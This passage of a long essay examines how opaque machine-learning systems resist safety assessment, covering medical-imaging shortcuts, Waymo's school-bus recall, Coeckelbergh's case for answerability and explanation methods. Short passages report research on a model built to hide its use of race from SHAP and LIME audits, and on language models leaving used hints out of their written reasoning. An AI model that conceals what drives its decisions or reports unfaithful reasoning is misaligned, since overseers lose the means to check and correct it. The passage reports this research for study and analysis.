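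Zech and colleagues then calculated that a model would score 0.86 if it ignored the lungs and ranked images only by where they came from. Networks identified the institution correctly for more than 99.9% of images. This does not prove that the pneumonia network relied on the source of the image, but an assessor who saw only the score of 0.93 could not have known how much of it came from detecting disease.

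Much newer systems have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues tested general-purpose AI models on illustrated diagnostic questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, answered about 81% correctly with the images and 68% without them. Some of the correct answers without images are legitimate, because a written case history can give the diagnosis away. So the researchers took a set of questions and replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. In many cases, the model had apparently associated the text with an answer and made little use of the picture. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, but a high score on an illustrated exam still does not show that a model used the illustrations.

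### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. It can raise the error rate without any change to the model. Suppose a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in heavy snow. In a city without snow, it misses 0.1%. In a city where a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians take place in heavy snow, it misses

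0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

or about eleven times as many. The calculation is easy for anyone who knows that snow matters and has measured its effect. With a hand-written rule, an engineer can often work out what matters from the rule itself: if it depends on a lidar reading, then anything that scatters laser light is a concern. With a network, the engineer has to guess which conditions to measure. Snow is an obvious guess, but a new design of street lamp is not.

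Epic's sepsis score, the proprietary model described earlier, did much worse outside the company's own tests. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the same scale that Zech's group used. At the University of Michigan's hospital, Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, and the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. The failure also shows that distribution shift affects models with a simple formula. In principle, a hospital could have checked which terms in the formula depended on local habits, such as when doctors order a test, but Epic kept the formula secret. With a neural network, that check would have been hard even for Epic.

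### Failures that nobody would guess

Testers can't try every input, so they divide inputs into groups and assume the software treats all members of a group alike. For example, if the braking rule works for objects at 10 and 30 metres, and the same line of code handles both, it will work at 20 metres. ISO 26262 recommends this method, along with testing at the boundaries between groups.

Neural networks often violate the assumption. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn et al., 2019) used computer graphics to show a standard image classifier familiar objects in unusual positions. The classifier was highly confident when it recognised a school bus in its normal position, and also when it labelled a tilted or overturned bus a garbage truck, a punching bag or a snowplough. For objects that it recognised easily in ordinary poses, it was wrong in 97% of all possible poses, and small rotations could change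 its answer.

That classifier is old, and current ones make fewer such mistakes, but the difficulty for an assessor remains. A person knows that a bus at a slightly different angle is still a bus, and will design tests that take this for granted. Human testers mostly think of errors that humans might make. They will test for fog and darkness, but they may never test the combination of tilt and background that makes a particular network fail.

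### Confirming a repair: the school-bus recall

Retraining a neural network may change every weight slightly, and a reviewer cannot tell from the differences what the network will now do. When engineers repair ordinary software, a reviewer can compare the old and new versions line by line. For example, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing changed a flight-control function that had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The new version compares two sensors and acts only once per event, and regulators could look for both changes in the code before testing them.

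Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a repair has worked. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

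Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. Its cars have features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, these features could cause a car waiting for a school bus to register that it was in the way and drive on. They had not caused this problem before the release. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, uses the phrase "changing anything changes everything" for this kind of side effect.

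Between 5 and 17 November, before the recall, Waymo installed an update that made its cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way. The company reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all from before the update was complete, and no collisions. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up times. On 24 November Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it had developed a fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its updates were sufficient and declined to suspend service.

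The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026 (School Transportation News, *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). A Waymo vehicle passed another Austin school bus on 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

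Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update, but this does not show that the update failed to make the cars safer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, while the period afterwards lasted nearly a year, so there could be more incidents after the update even if each encounter with a school bus had become safer. Calculating the rate requires the number of incidents and the number of encounters in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes from the filing that NHTSA keeps its total confidential. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, has said only that its cars navigate "thousands" of encounters a week (quoted in Education Week, 2026).

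Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is limited evidence of improvement, because the period includes the summer holidays and a citation usually requires a camera or an officer to catch the violation. By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a conclusion.

The cause of the later incidents is also unsettled, and at least one does not fit Waymo's original account. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

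The November update could have worked as intended in this case and still not have prevented the violation. A rule to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals is easy to read and check, but it works only if the car has recognized such a bus. Here the car apparently needed help with that and got a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the others in Austin.

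Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, also doubts Waymo's account of the earlier incidents. Waymo described cars that stopped or were stopping and then set off again, but Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. He speculates that a move to end-to-end learning may be responsible. Waymo has not confirmed this, and its recall report does not specify whether the August 2025 change involved retraining a network or rewriting code. However, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that it had collected data with the school district on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its engineers suspected a problem with recognising the signals as well as with deciding how to respond.

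Waymo's engineers may know precisely what went wrong each time, so the case does not prove that they were unable to understand their own software. But nobody outside the company could confirm the repair by inspecting it, and Waymo's validation before the release did not prevent further violations.

### Are ordinary software and human drivers any different?

Conventional software can be opaque too, and a standard that relies on readable code offers little protection if nobody can understand the code. In a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over a Toyota Camry that had accelerated unexpectedly and crashed, the software expert Michael Barr testified that the code controlling the throttle was so complex that it was practically unmaintainable. NASA engineers had earlier examined Toyota's electronics for the US government and found no electronic cause for such incidents.

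Still, after months with the source code, Barr could name specific defects. One was that a single corrupted bit in memory could halt the task that controlled the throttle, and the car's monitoring system might not detect it. Toyota disputed that this had caused the crash, but both sides could argue about a specific mechanism that an engineer could remove. Bad code is opaque in practice, and good engineering can make it less so. Engineers do not yet have a comparable way to make a large neural network less opaque.

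Human drivers are opaque too. Nobody can inspect how a driver's brain makes decisions, yet society lets people drive after a test that takes less than an hour. People also pass school buses illegally, as the drivers of five other vehicles did with the bus in Austin on 12 January. It may therefore seem unfair to demand more of a machine that has driven over 200 million miles.

An examiner can learn a lot about a human driver from a short test because the examiner already knows how people see and learn. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a yellow coat, so there is no need to test both. The examiner has no such background knowledge about a neural network, so each test result supports fewer conclusions about other situations. Statistical methods are needed to estimate how many miles of driving could make up for this.

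Human drivers also respond to correction. Koopman quotes an Austin school police official who said that about 98% of those who received a school-bus ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. This figure is more informative than a comparison of violation rates, because a driver who gets a ticket knows what to do differently at the next bus. By Koopman's rough figures, Waymo's fleet of about 200 cars in Austin committed 24 violations, compared with a violation rate of around 1% among human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and meets many more buses than a private car.

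Human drivers' mistakes are also largely independent. If one driver misjudges a school bus, drivers in the next city are no more likely to do so. Waymo's August 2025 software release, by contrast, put the same fault into about 3,000 cars within weeks. The company could also update all of them in under two weeks, far faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 people, but this helps only if the update works.

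## Why does Coeckelbergh call for transparency, and what do critics reply?

Safety assessors want to look inside a system to predict what it will do. The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh (2019) wants transparency for a different reason. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that people who act on a machine's output owe reasons to the people affected, and that they cannot give those reasons if the machine is opaque. One of his examples is a judge who relies on software that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending. If the offender asks why the software rated him a high risk, the judge cannot say, and the software's developers may not be able to either.

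### The argument in steps

Coeckelbergh writes in continuous prose, but his argument breaks down into these steps:

1. People are responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew what they were doing.
2. Knowing what one is doing includes knowing the instrument one is using.
3. Machines cannot be responsible, so responsibility for what they do stays with the people who develop and use them.
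4. When a system relies on opaque machine learning, even its developers do not know how it arrives at a particular decision.
5. People who rely on such a system therefore act partly in ignorance.
6. Responsible people must also be able to give reasons to those whom their actions affect.
7. They cannot do this if they do not know why the system produced the output they acted on.
8. Developers and users therefore need systems that are transparent enough to let them answer.

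The requirements of control and knowledge go back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which lists several things a person may be ignorant of when acting, including the instrument. Coeckelbergh remarks that philosophers have often ignored the instrument. He assumes, without argument, that machines cannot be responsible because they have neither free will nor awareness. He openly sets aside rival theories, including some that spread responsibility over networks of people and machines.

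The duty to give reasons is the more original part of Coeckelbergh's argument. Accounts of responsibility usually focus on who acted and what that person knew. Coeckelbergh adds the person affected by the action, whom he calls the responsibility *patient*. After a plane crash, the patients include the passengers' families. The person who acted has a duty to give patients reasons for the action, which is called *answerability*. Others may ask for reasons on behalf of a patient who cannot, such as a small child. Coeckelbergh regards answerability as a further justification for explainability, and perhaps the primary one.

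The claim about instruments is easier to dispute. One of Aristotle's examples is a man who thinks the point of a spear is covered when it is bare. He does not know what the spear will do to someone, and learning how it was made would not help him. By analogy, the driver of a car with phantom braking needs to know that the car may brake for no reason, and roughly when, but not how the weights in its neural network produce the braking. Coeckelbergh seems to ask for more, since he says that someone who uses a self-driving car all the time without knowing how it makes decisions does not, in a sense, know what they are doing.

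In practice, it is hard to separate knowing what a system will do from knowing how it works. People can tell what a spear will do by looking at its point, but nobody can list a neural network's possible mistakes in advance, partly because nobody understands how the network works.

### Many hands and many things

Philosophers speak of the problem of *many hands* when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Coeckelbergh lists those who might be responsible for the fatal Uber crash of 2018, from the software's developers to the state regulator. Machine learning involves even more people, because some supply the training data and others collect, sell or process it, often for a different purpose. Police might use face-recognition software that its developers meant for medicine.

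One response is that responsibility is distributed among all these people. Coeckelbergh accepts this but points out that it does not settle how much responsibility each of them bears. The shares need not be equal, and each party has an interest in playing down its own.

He adds a problem of *many things*, since any of the connected parts in a car or an aircraft may have contributed to an accident. It may be unclear whether the AI was at fault, because a broken sensor can send false readings to software that works as intended. Waymo's school-bus violations involved both problems, and a remote assistant's wrong answer contributed to at least one of the violations.

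Coeckelbergh therefore wants systems to be traceable, with records of what each person and each part of the system did, and when. Companies can keep such records even for a model that nobody can interpret. A log may show that a sensor sent a false reading two seconds before a crash, even if nobody can follow what the network did with it.

### The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX

One of Coeckelbergh's examples of ignorance about an instrument is a Boeing 737 MAX pilot who struggles to control the aircraft and does not know why its software keeps pushing the nose down. Afterwards, the manufacturer and the airline cannot explain very well to the families what happened.

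MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down, involved no machine learning. Boeing's engineers had written it to act when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. (Coeckelbergh calls the system an autopilot, but MCAS worked only while the autopilot was off.) The engineers could have explained each of its commands, but the pilots could not because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

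Coeckelbergh says that his point holds for advanced automation in general, "machine learning AI or not". This is true of answerability, because the families had the same claim to reasons whatever kind of software was on board. But the example does not support the claim that learned models pose a special problem. The pilots didn't know what the function did because a company had withheld information that could have been given on a page in the manual, whereas no such page could explain a neural network that its own developers cannot follow.

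### How much transparency he asks for

Coeckelbergh does not demand absolute transparency. People rarely give each other complete causal accounts; they pick out what the other person wants to know. He thinks developers and users of AI should not have to explain more than anyone else.

Suppose a woman asks why a clinic has referred her to an eye specialist. She probably wants to hear that the software found signs of bleeding in her retinal photograph, and perhaps how often it is wrong. A list of the model's weights would be useless to her. The system must be transparent enough for the clinician to give this answer, and the clinician must be willing and able to work out what she is asking. Coeckelbergh recommends asking people who may be affected by a system what explanations they need. He also suggests giving them a legal right to an explanation, beyond a right to know that AI is in use.

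Coeckelbergh wants humans to explain the decisions machines make, using what a machine displays about its decision only as material for their own answer. If a hospital installs software that shows reasons on a screen and then refers every complaint to the screen, no person has answered those complaints.

Some automation may be too fast for anyone to answer for. A missile-defence system may have to fire before a human can respond, and trading software makes too many decisions too quickly. Coeckelbergh writes that the question "Why?" always comes too late in such cases, and that society should consider whether to allow so much automation there. Engineers could still use good logs to explain a launch afterwards, so his worry must be that no person had any reasons at the moment of firing, which a log cannot supply later.

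### Does opacity leave nobody responsible?

If responsibility requires control and knowledge, people who had neither may not be responsible for what a machine did. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the *responsibility gap*. A responsibility gap, in which nobody is at fault, differs from the problem of many hands, in which several people are at fault and it is hard to work out their shares. An example of the problem of many hands is the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, in which nearly 200 people died.

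*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, denies that lost control or opacity necessarily creates a responsibility gap. Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car at that moment, but she is responsible because she knew the risk when she decided to drive. Similarly, someone who uses an autonomous car knows, or should know, that it might hit a cyclist, even if they cannot predict when or understand how it makes decisions.

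This is a good reply for foreseeable kinds of accident, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The chapter is less convincing when it singles out the user as the culprit, including the occupant of a self-driving car. A robotaxi passenger has no more control over the software than a bus passenger has over the driver. The company that put the car on the road is more like the driver with epilepsy.

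Coeckelbergh does not accept ignorance as an easy excuse. He treats relying on a system one does not understand as a failing in itself, and possibly as a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility. His argument needs this claim because otherwise a company could escape blame by making its systems more opaque.

### From answering for accidents to preventing them

Coeckelbergh's paper is mainly about responsibility, and it offers no data on whether transparent systems have fewer accidents. It connects to safety through *forward-looking* responsibility, a duty to make things go well, and asks how people can develop cars and aircraft in a way that helps prevent accidents. Backward-looking responsibility, by contrast, concerns who must answer for something that has already happened.

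The argument supports a conclusion about safety only if people who expect to have to explain a system's decisions look harder for its faults, and if the information that lets them explain those decisions also helps them remove the faults. Both assumptions are plausible, but an explanation can let people answer for a decision without helping them fix the system.

The 737 MAX illustrates the difference. After the first crash, in October 2018, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping unwanted nose-down movements. A second crew crashed in March 2019 even though, according to the preliminary investigation report, they had begun that procedure. Telling pilots more was not enough, so Boeing had to change the software, which its engineers could do because they understood how it worked.

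*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that blame is not essential to prevention either, since a programmer who corrects a faulty system can prevent a repetition whether or not anyone deserved punishment. It adds that a system may have so many layers that its designer cannot see the problem and therefore cannot fix it. Engineers who understand a system are better able to repair it, whoever is responsible for the accident, and this supports Coeckelbergh's conclusion for a different reason.

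Users, too, need different knowledge if the aim is to prevent harm. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Dina Babushkina focuses on the decision before an action, when a person can still avoid the harm, rather than on blame afterwards. She imagines someone who must decide whether to adopt an animal without seeing it, using software that estimates how likely the animal is to be a dog rather than a wolf. The software has a high success rate, but it recognizes wolves by the snow that appeared in all its training photographs of them. Someone who knew only the success rate might take home a wolf photographed on grass, so they would need to know about this shortcut to protect their family.

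Coeckelbergh's book *AI Ethics* (2020) starts from the same conditions of control and knowledge. According to Santoni de Sio's review, *Ethics of AI* (2021), the book presents explainability as both a social and a technical challenge, since ordinary people need a way to get explanations. It also raises the question of what counts as a good explanation in different contexts. These points make answerability more practical, but they do not show that it reduces accidents.

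### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Some critics reply that doctors have always used tools they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. These critics argue that if evidence shows a treatment helps, it would be cruel to withhold it until somebody can explain it.

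Explanations in medicine have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer, because in theory this would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials proved the theory false. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in a large trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate. On this view, a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box accepts more wrong diagnoses in return for an explanation that may be false.

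The same critics, however, think the prediction in the asthma case was accurate and that the error would have been to use it for a decision it did not fit. They conclude that hospitals should approve a model for one specific use, test it in that use and discourage all others, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

This objection succeeds against anyone who thinks responsible use always requires knowledge of a mechanism. But a doctor who prescribes lithium can still answer for her decision by describing the evidence, the side effects and the alternatives. Coeckelbergh's demand for systems that are transparent *enough* leaves room for this kind of answer.

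The comparison with drugs also has limits, because a developer may retrain a model within weeks, while a lithium tablet will be the same next year. Accuracy tests had also missed the asthma problem, which a readable rule revealed.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that a preference for interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer such systems to more accurate black boxes, and that designers should take this into account, since an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

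### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer *computational reliabilism*, a theory of when a doctor may trust a black box. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose a hospital uses software to calculate chemotherapy doses. Its reliability can be assessed without anyone following the calculation. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result reflects the central features of the model or a poor simplification. The software's past successes and failures also count as evidence, as does the judgement of experts.

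Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation software only shifts the problem from the algorithm to the software that explains it. To make an opaque algorithm *A* transparent, developers build a second program *P* that shows, for instance, how the size and colour of a mole led *A* to classify it as a melanoma. But *P* may ignore something important, and the doctor can't see how *P* works any better than how *A* works. A third program that explained *P* would have the same problem.

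Durán and Jongsma's own theory suggests an answer, because if a good record can justify trust in *A* without anyone seeing how it works, it can also justify trust in *P*. Engineers can build such a record by changing the causes that *P* names, as Motional's researchers did when they removed the cone. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* maintains that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. Durán and Jongsma eventually add transparency to their own indicators of reliability and even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it.

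Durán and Jongsma are careful about how much reliability can justify. Suppose reliable software predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both put safety first, and the prediction does not determine which of them is right. The doctors have to make that decision and take responsibility for it, and they can do so without explaining the algorithm. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma's reply, *Response to our reviewers*, discusses reliabilism as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for trust.

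Durán and Jongsma address responsibility gaps by pointing out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they don't fully understand them. However, other people do understand the scanners, so a hospital can call an engineer to find out why one produced a strange image. There may be no such person to call when an opaque model produces a strange diagnosis.

A system can also be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge this, citing Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment system whose reliability differed between a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen. A good record therefore justifies trust only where conditions are similar, and opacity makes it hard to judge whether they are.

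### Do critics of AI apply a double standard?

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) object that people expect more transparency from machines than from each other. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli and colleagues reject the assumption that anyone can effectively inspect a human decision. A doctor who explains a diagnosis may sincerely give reasons that occurred to her only after she made it, and patients generally accept such reasons.

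Coeckelbergh can agree with most of this, because he directs his demand at people. A judge who justified a sentence with "I had a feeling about him" would not have given an adequate reason. By the same standard, neither would a judge who said "The software gave him a high score" but knew nothing about what the score depends on.

The objection weakens one part of the case for answerability. If people often make up their reasons afterwards, those reasons are poor evidence of what caused a decision, and an engineer who wants to prevent the next mistake should treat them with caution. But a person who gives a reason is still committed to applying it in similar cases. A doctor who says she withheld a drug because of a patient's weak kidneys has to do the same for the next patient with weak kidneys, or explain why that case is different.

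### Restricting machines and contesting their decisions

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, would rather restrict an opaque machine than make it transparent. In robotics, a robot's *envelope* is the space it can reach. A dishwasher is effective because it works inside a closed box. A humanoid robot washing up at the sink would have to deal with everything in the kitchen, and might mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

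Robbins says that people need to know an AI system's training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries to put an envelope around it, but not how it reaches its decisions. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only make a legal move whatever the input, so it cannot hurt anybody.

Robbins also warns that a demand for reasons could destroy what makes these systems useful. A program that recognises skin cancer may work well because it does not use reasons that people can put into words. This is a fair objection to forcing a model to reason as a dermatologist would, but it does not rule out readable models, which can also find patterns that nobody had thought of, such as the asthma rule.

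Robbins applies his test to software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A false alarm might send an ambulance unnecessarily. If the software misses a real cardiac arrest, he argues, the consequences are the same as they would be without it. This is true only if the absence of an alert doesn't influence the operator. An operator who has learned to trust the software may ask fewer questions, leaving the caller worse off. A safe envelope must therefore account for the people who use the machine.

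Driverless cars fail the test, because almost anything can happen on a road and a wrong output can kill. Robbins says that an effective envelope would exclude pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and that using a machine is unethical if its envelope is too difficult to create. Robotaxi companies have since created partial envelopes by limiting their cars to certain areas, but school buses can still enter those areas. Statistics are needed to judge whether the companies' accident records are good enough to answer Robbins.

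Robbins's proposal also requires a good deal of transparency. He notes that skin-cancer programs trained mostly on images of fair skin do poorly on darker skin. A clinic can restrict such a program to suitable patients only if the developer discloses what the training data contained. Robbins also agrees that people deserve an explanation of decisions that may harm their prospects, such as decisions about loans, and he would bar opaque algorithms from making such decisions.

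People can also object to a decision without knowing how a machine reached it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley (2020) distinguishes *outward* transparency, which is honesty about a system's purpose, abilities and use, from *functional* transparency about its inner workings. He tentatively proposes contestability as a substitute when functional transparency cannot be achieved. A human could review disputed decisions, developers could ask users during design whether the results seem accurate and fair, and the system could learn from challenges as negative feedback.

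His main example is COMPAS, a program that courts in several US states have used to assess an offender's risk of committing another crime, based on 137 questions. Some defendants could not cross-examine it as they could a human witness, and Walmsley considers this as serious as the secrecy of the formula. Drivers can also contest a car's behavior without being able to explain it, as the phantom-braking complaints that prompted an investigation show.

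Contestability is limited as a safety measure because a system can cause harm before anyone can challenge its decision. A pedestrian cannot appeal against the path of a car in the way that a patient can seek a second opinion before an operation. Walmsley himself warns that human review could make time-critical systems too slow. Reviewers may also show automation bias. He cites experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

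Challenges are also hard to win without information. Walmsley observes that discrimination against one person is harder to confirm than a pattern across many, because someone can usually find a plausible argument for a single decision. A defendant who does not know what went into the score will struggle to rebut that argument. A right to object also achieves little unless somebody has a duty to reply, so contestability depends on answerability and cannot replace it.

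### Trusting institutions and trained people

In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) suggests making the whole social and technical setting of AI worthy of trust, rather than just the system. Similarly, passengers board aircraft they do not understand because they trust the manufacturers, the regulators and the investigators who examine crashes.

Boeing's code for the 737 MAX was readable, but the US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand what MCAS could do. An institution that oversees an unreadable model can check even less, so it relies more on tests and on what the developer discloses.

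Wood and Rebera put more weight on the people who use opaque systems. By default, they would not deploy such a system unless it clearly improves the outcome. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can exhaust. They imagine a military commander who can handle the present threats herself but would make worse decisions if the enemy opened another front. If neither her colleagues nor more predictable systems can relieve her enough, she might use an opaque system only to shoot down incoming missiles and drones, which would save her judgement for other decisions. In their view, she would remain responsible even for the tasks the machine takes over, because responsibility can never pass to a machine.

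Wood and Rebera suggest that a skilled operator can get to know a system as a handler gets to know an animal, by learning the small cues that show what it is about to do. Explanations may help, but they cannot replace experience. The comparison works best for a system that stays the same, because retraining may change how a model behaves and make old cues misleading. Even long experience may not include the rare failures that matter most.

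The commander also has to judge her own limits when she is already close to them. Wood and Rebera reply in part that superiors should keep opaque systems away from people who lack the character or judgement to use them. According to Santoni de Sio, Coeckelbergh warns in *AI Ethics* that technology and society may change too fast for people to develop the practical wisdom that Wood and Rebera rely on.

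## Do explanations help people predict and prevent failures?

An explanation can help prevent a failure only if it gives the real cause of an output and somebody acts differently because of it. Researchers usually test these conditions separately. Computer scientists check whether explanations are faithful to the model, while psychologists and doctors observe what people do with them. An explanation may be faithful but take too long to read in a moving car, or it may persuade a doctor despite being false.

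### Heat maps and feature scores

Some image classifiers display heat maps, which are coloured overlays on the image. Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing them, uses the coarse grids of numbers that an image network produces in its later layers. Each grid responds to some pattern. For a chest X-ray, Grad-CAM calculates how much the network's pneumonia score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly. It multiplies each grid by that amount, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the X-ray. A red patch on the left lung means that patterns there raised the score.

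The method that draws a heat map may highlight something other than what the network used. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. The networks could no longer recognise anything, so their heat maps should have changed completely. The maps drawn by a method called Grad-CAM did, but another method, guided backpropagation, kept producing nearly the same picture, which mostly traced the edges of the object. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that heat maps can also change depending on how software prepares the image.

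Other methods give each input a score. The best known is SHAP, which can be illustrated with the invented infection score from earlier. A patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate level of 4 had a risk of 33%. The same formula gives 4% for a comparison patient with a heart rate of 80 and a lactate level of 1. Raising the comparison patient's heart rate to 110 adds 6 percentage points if the lactate is still 1, and 16 points if it is already 4. SHAP averages these two increases, so the heart rate's score is 11 points. The lactate's score, calculated the same way, is 18 points, and the two scores add up to the full difference of 29 points. With 20 inputs, there are more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders in which to change them, so the software usually takes shortcuts or estimates the average.

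SHAP's scores correctly describe how one patient's risk differs from another's, but they depend on which patient is used for comparison and don't reveal the steps inside the model. They can also hide what a model does. SHAP estimates each input's contribution by running the model on artificial records that combine values from several real people. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that used race for real people's records and a harmless feature for artificial ones. The explanations then often attributed the model's decisions to the harmless feature.

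### Models built on named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has to base its output on concepts that people have named. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What’s in the Bottle?*, describe such models as passing every prediction through intermediate concepts that people can ideally understand. For a knee X-ray, one part of the model, *g*, might estimate how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs. A second part, *h*, then grades the arthritis from these estimates alone:

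*c* = *g*(*x*), grade = *h*(*c*)

If *h* is a weighted sum, a doctor can see how much the estimate for bone spurs added to the grade. A doctor who sees no bone spurs can also correct that estimate and get a new grade.

This design is faithful by construction in the step from concepts to grade, because *h* receives only the concepts. But *g* is still a neural network, and nobody can see how it found bone spurs in the pixels. The concept names may also be inaccurate. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that concept values can carry information beyond what their names describe. For instance, an estimate of 0.72 for bone spurs instead of 0.71 might give *h* information about which machine took the X-ray.

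### Do driving models act on the reasons they write?

A written reason doesn't necessarily reflect how a driving model computed its path, because the model may still use the camera images alone. Researchers can test this by removing or changing the text while keeping the images the same, much as Motional's team tested the cone.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Xurui Song and colleagues (2025) trained driving models on scenes with matching written reasoning, then left out one kind of information at a time. The models planned almost as well without the reasoning, but much worse without the car's recent motion and its route. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not determine the plan. That may be truer of ordinary traffic than of emergencies, since a car on a quiet road usually does well by carrying on as before. But investigators would most want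 to rely on the written reasoning in emergencies.

Models can also write convincing reasons without using the camera images. For *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues gave 12 models clear images, damaged images or no images, and asked them about driving scenes. The models often gave plausible answers without any image, apparently from general knowledge of traffic.

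*Alpamayo-R1* reports a gain in consistency between the model's text and its driving, but a model that writes "slow down" whenever it slows down is consistent even if the text has no influence on the path. Such consistency would still help a passenger predict the car's behavior if the text appeared early enough, but an engineer could not use it to identify what to repair.

General-purpose language models have the same weakness. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions that pointed to the answers. When the models evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but their written reasoning needs similar testing before anyone treats it as a record of how they decided.

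### The Concept-Wrapper Network

The display from the traffic cone test applies the idea of named concepts to a car. Researchers from MIT and Motional call it the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, and published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. They started from a planner that considers many possible paths. Its neural network condenses the scene into an embedding, which the last layer uses to give each path a score, called a reward.

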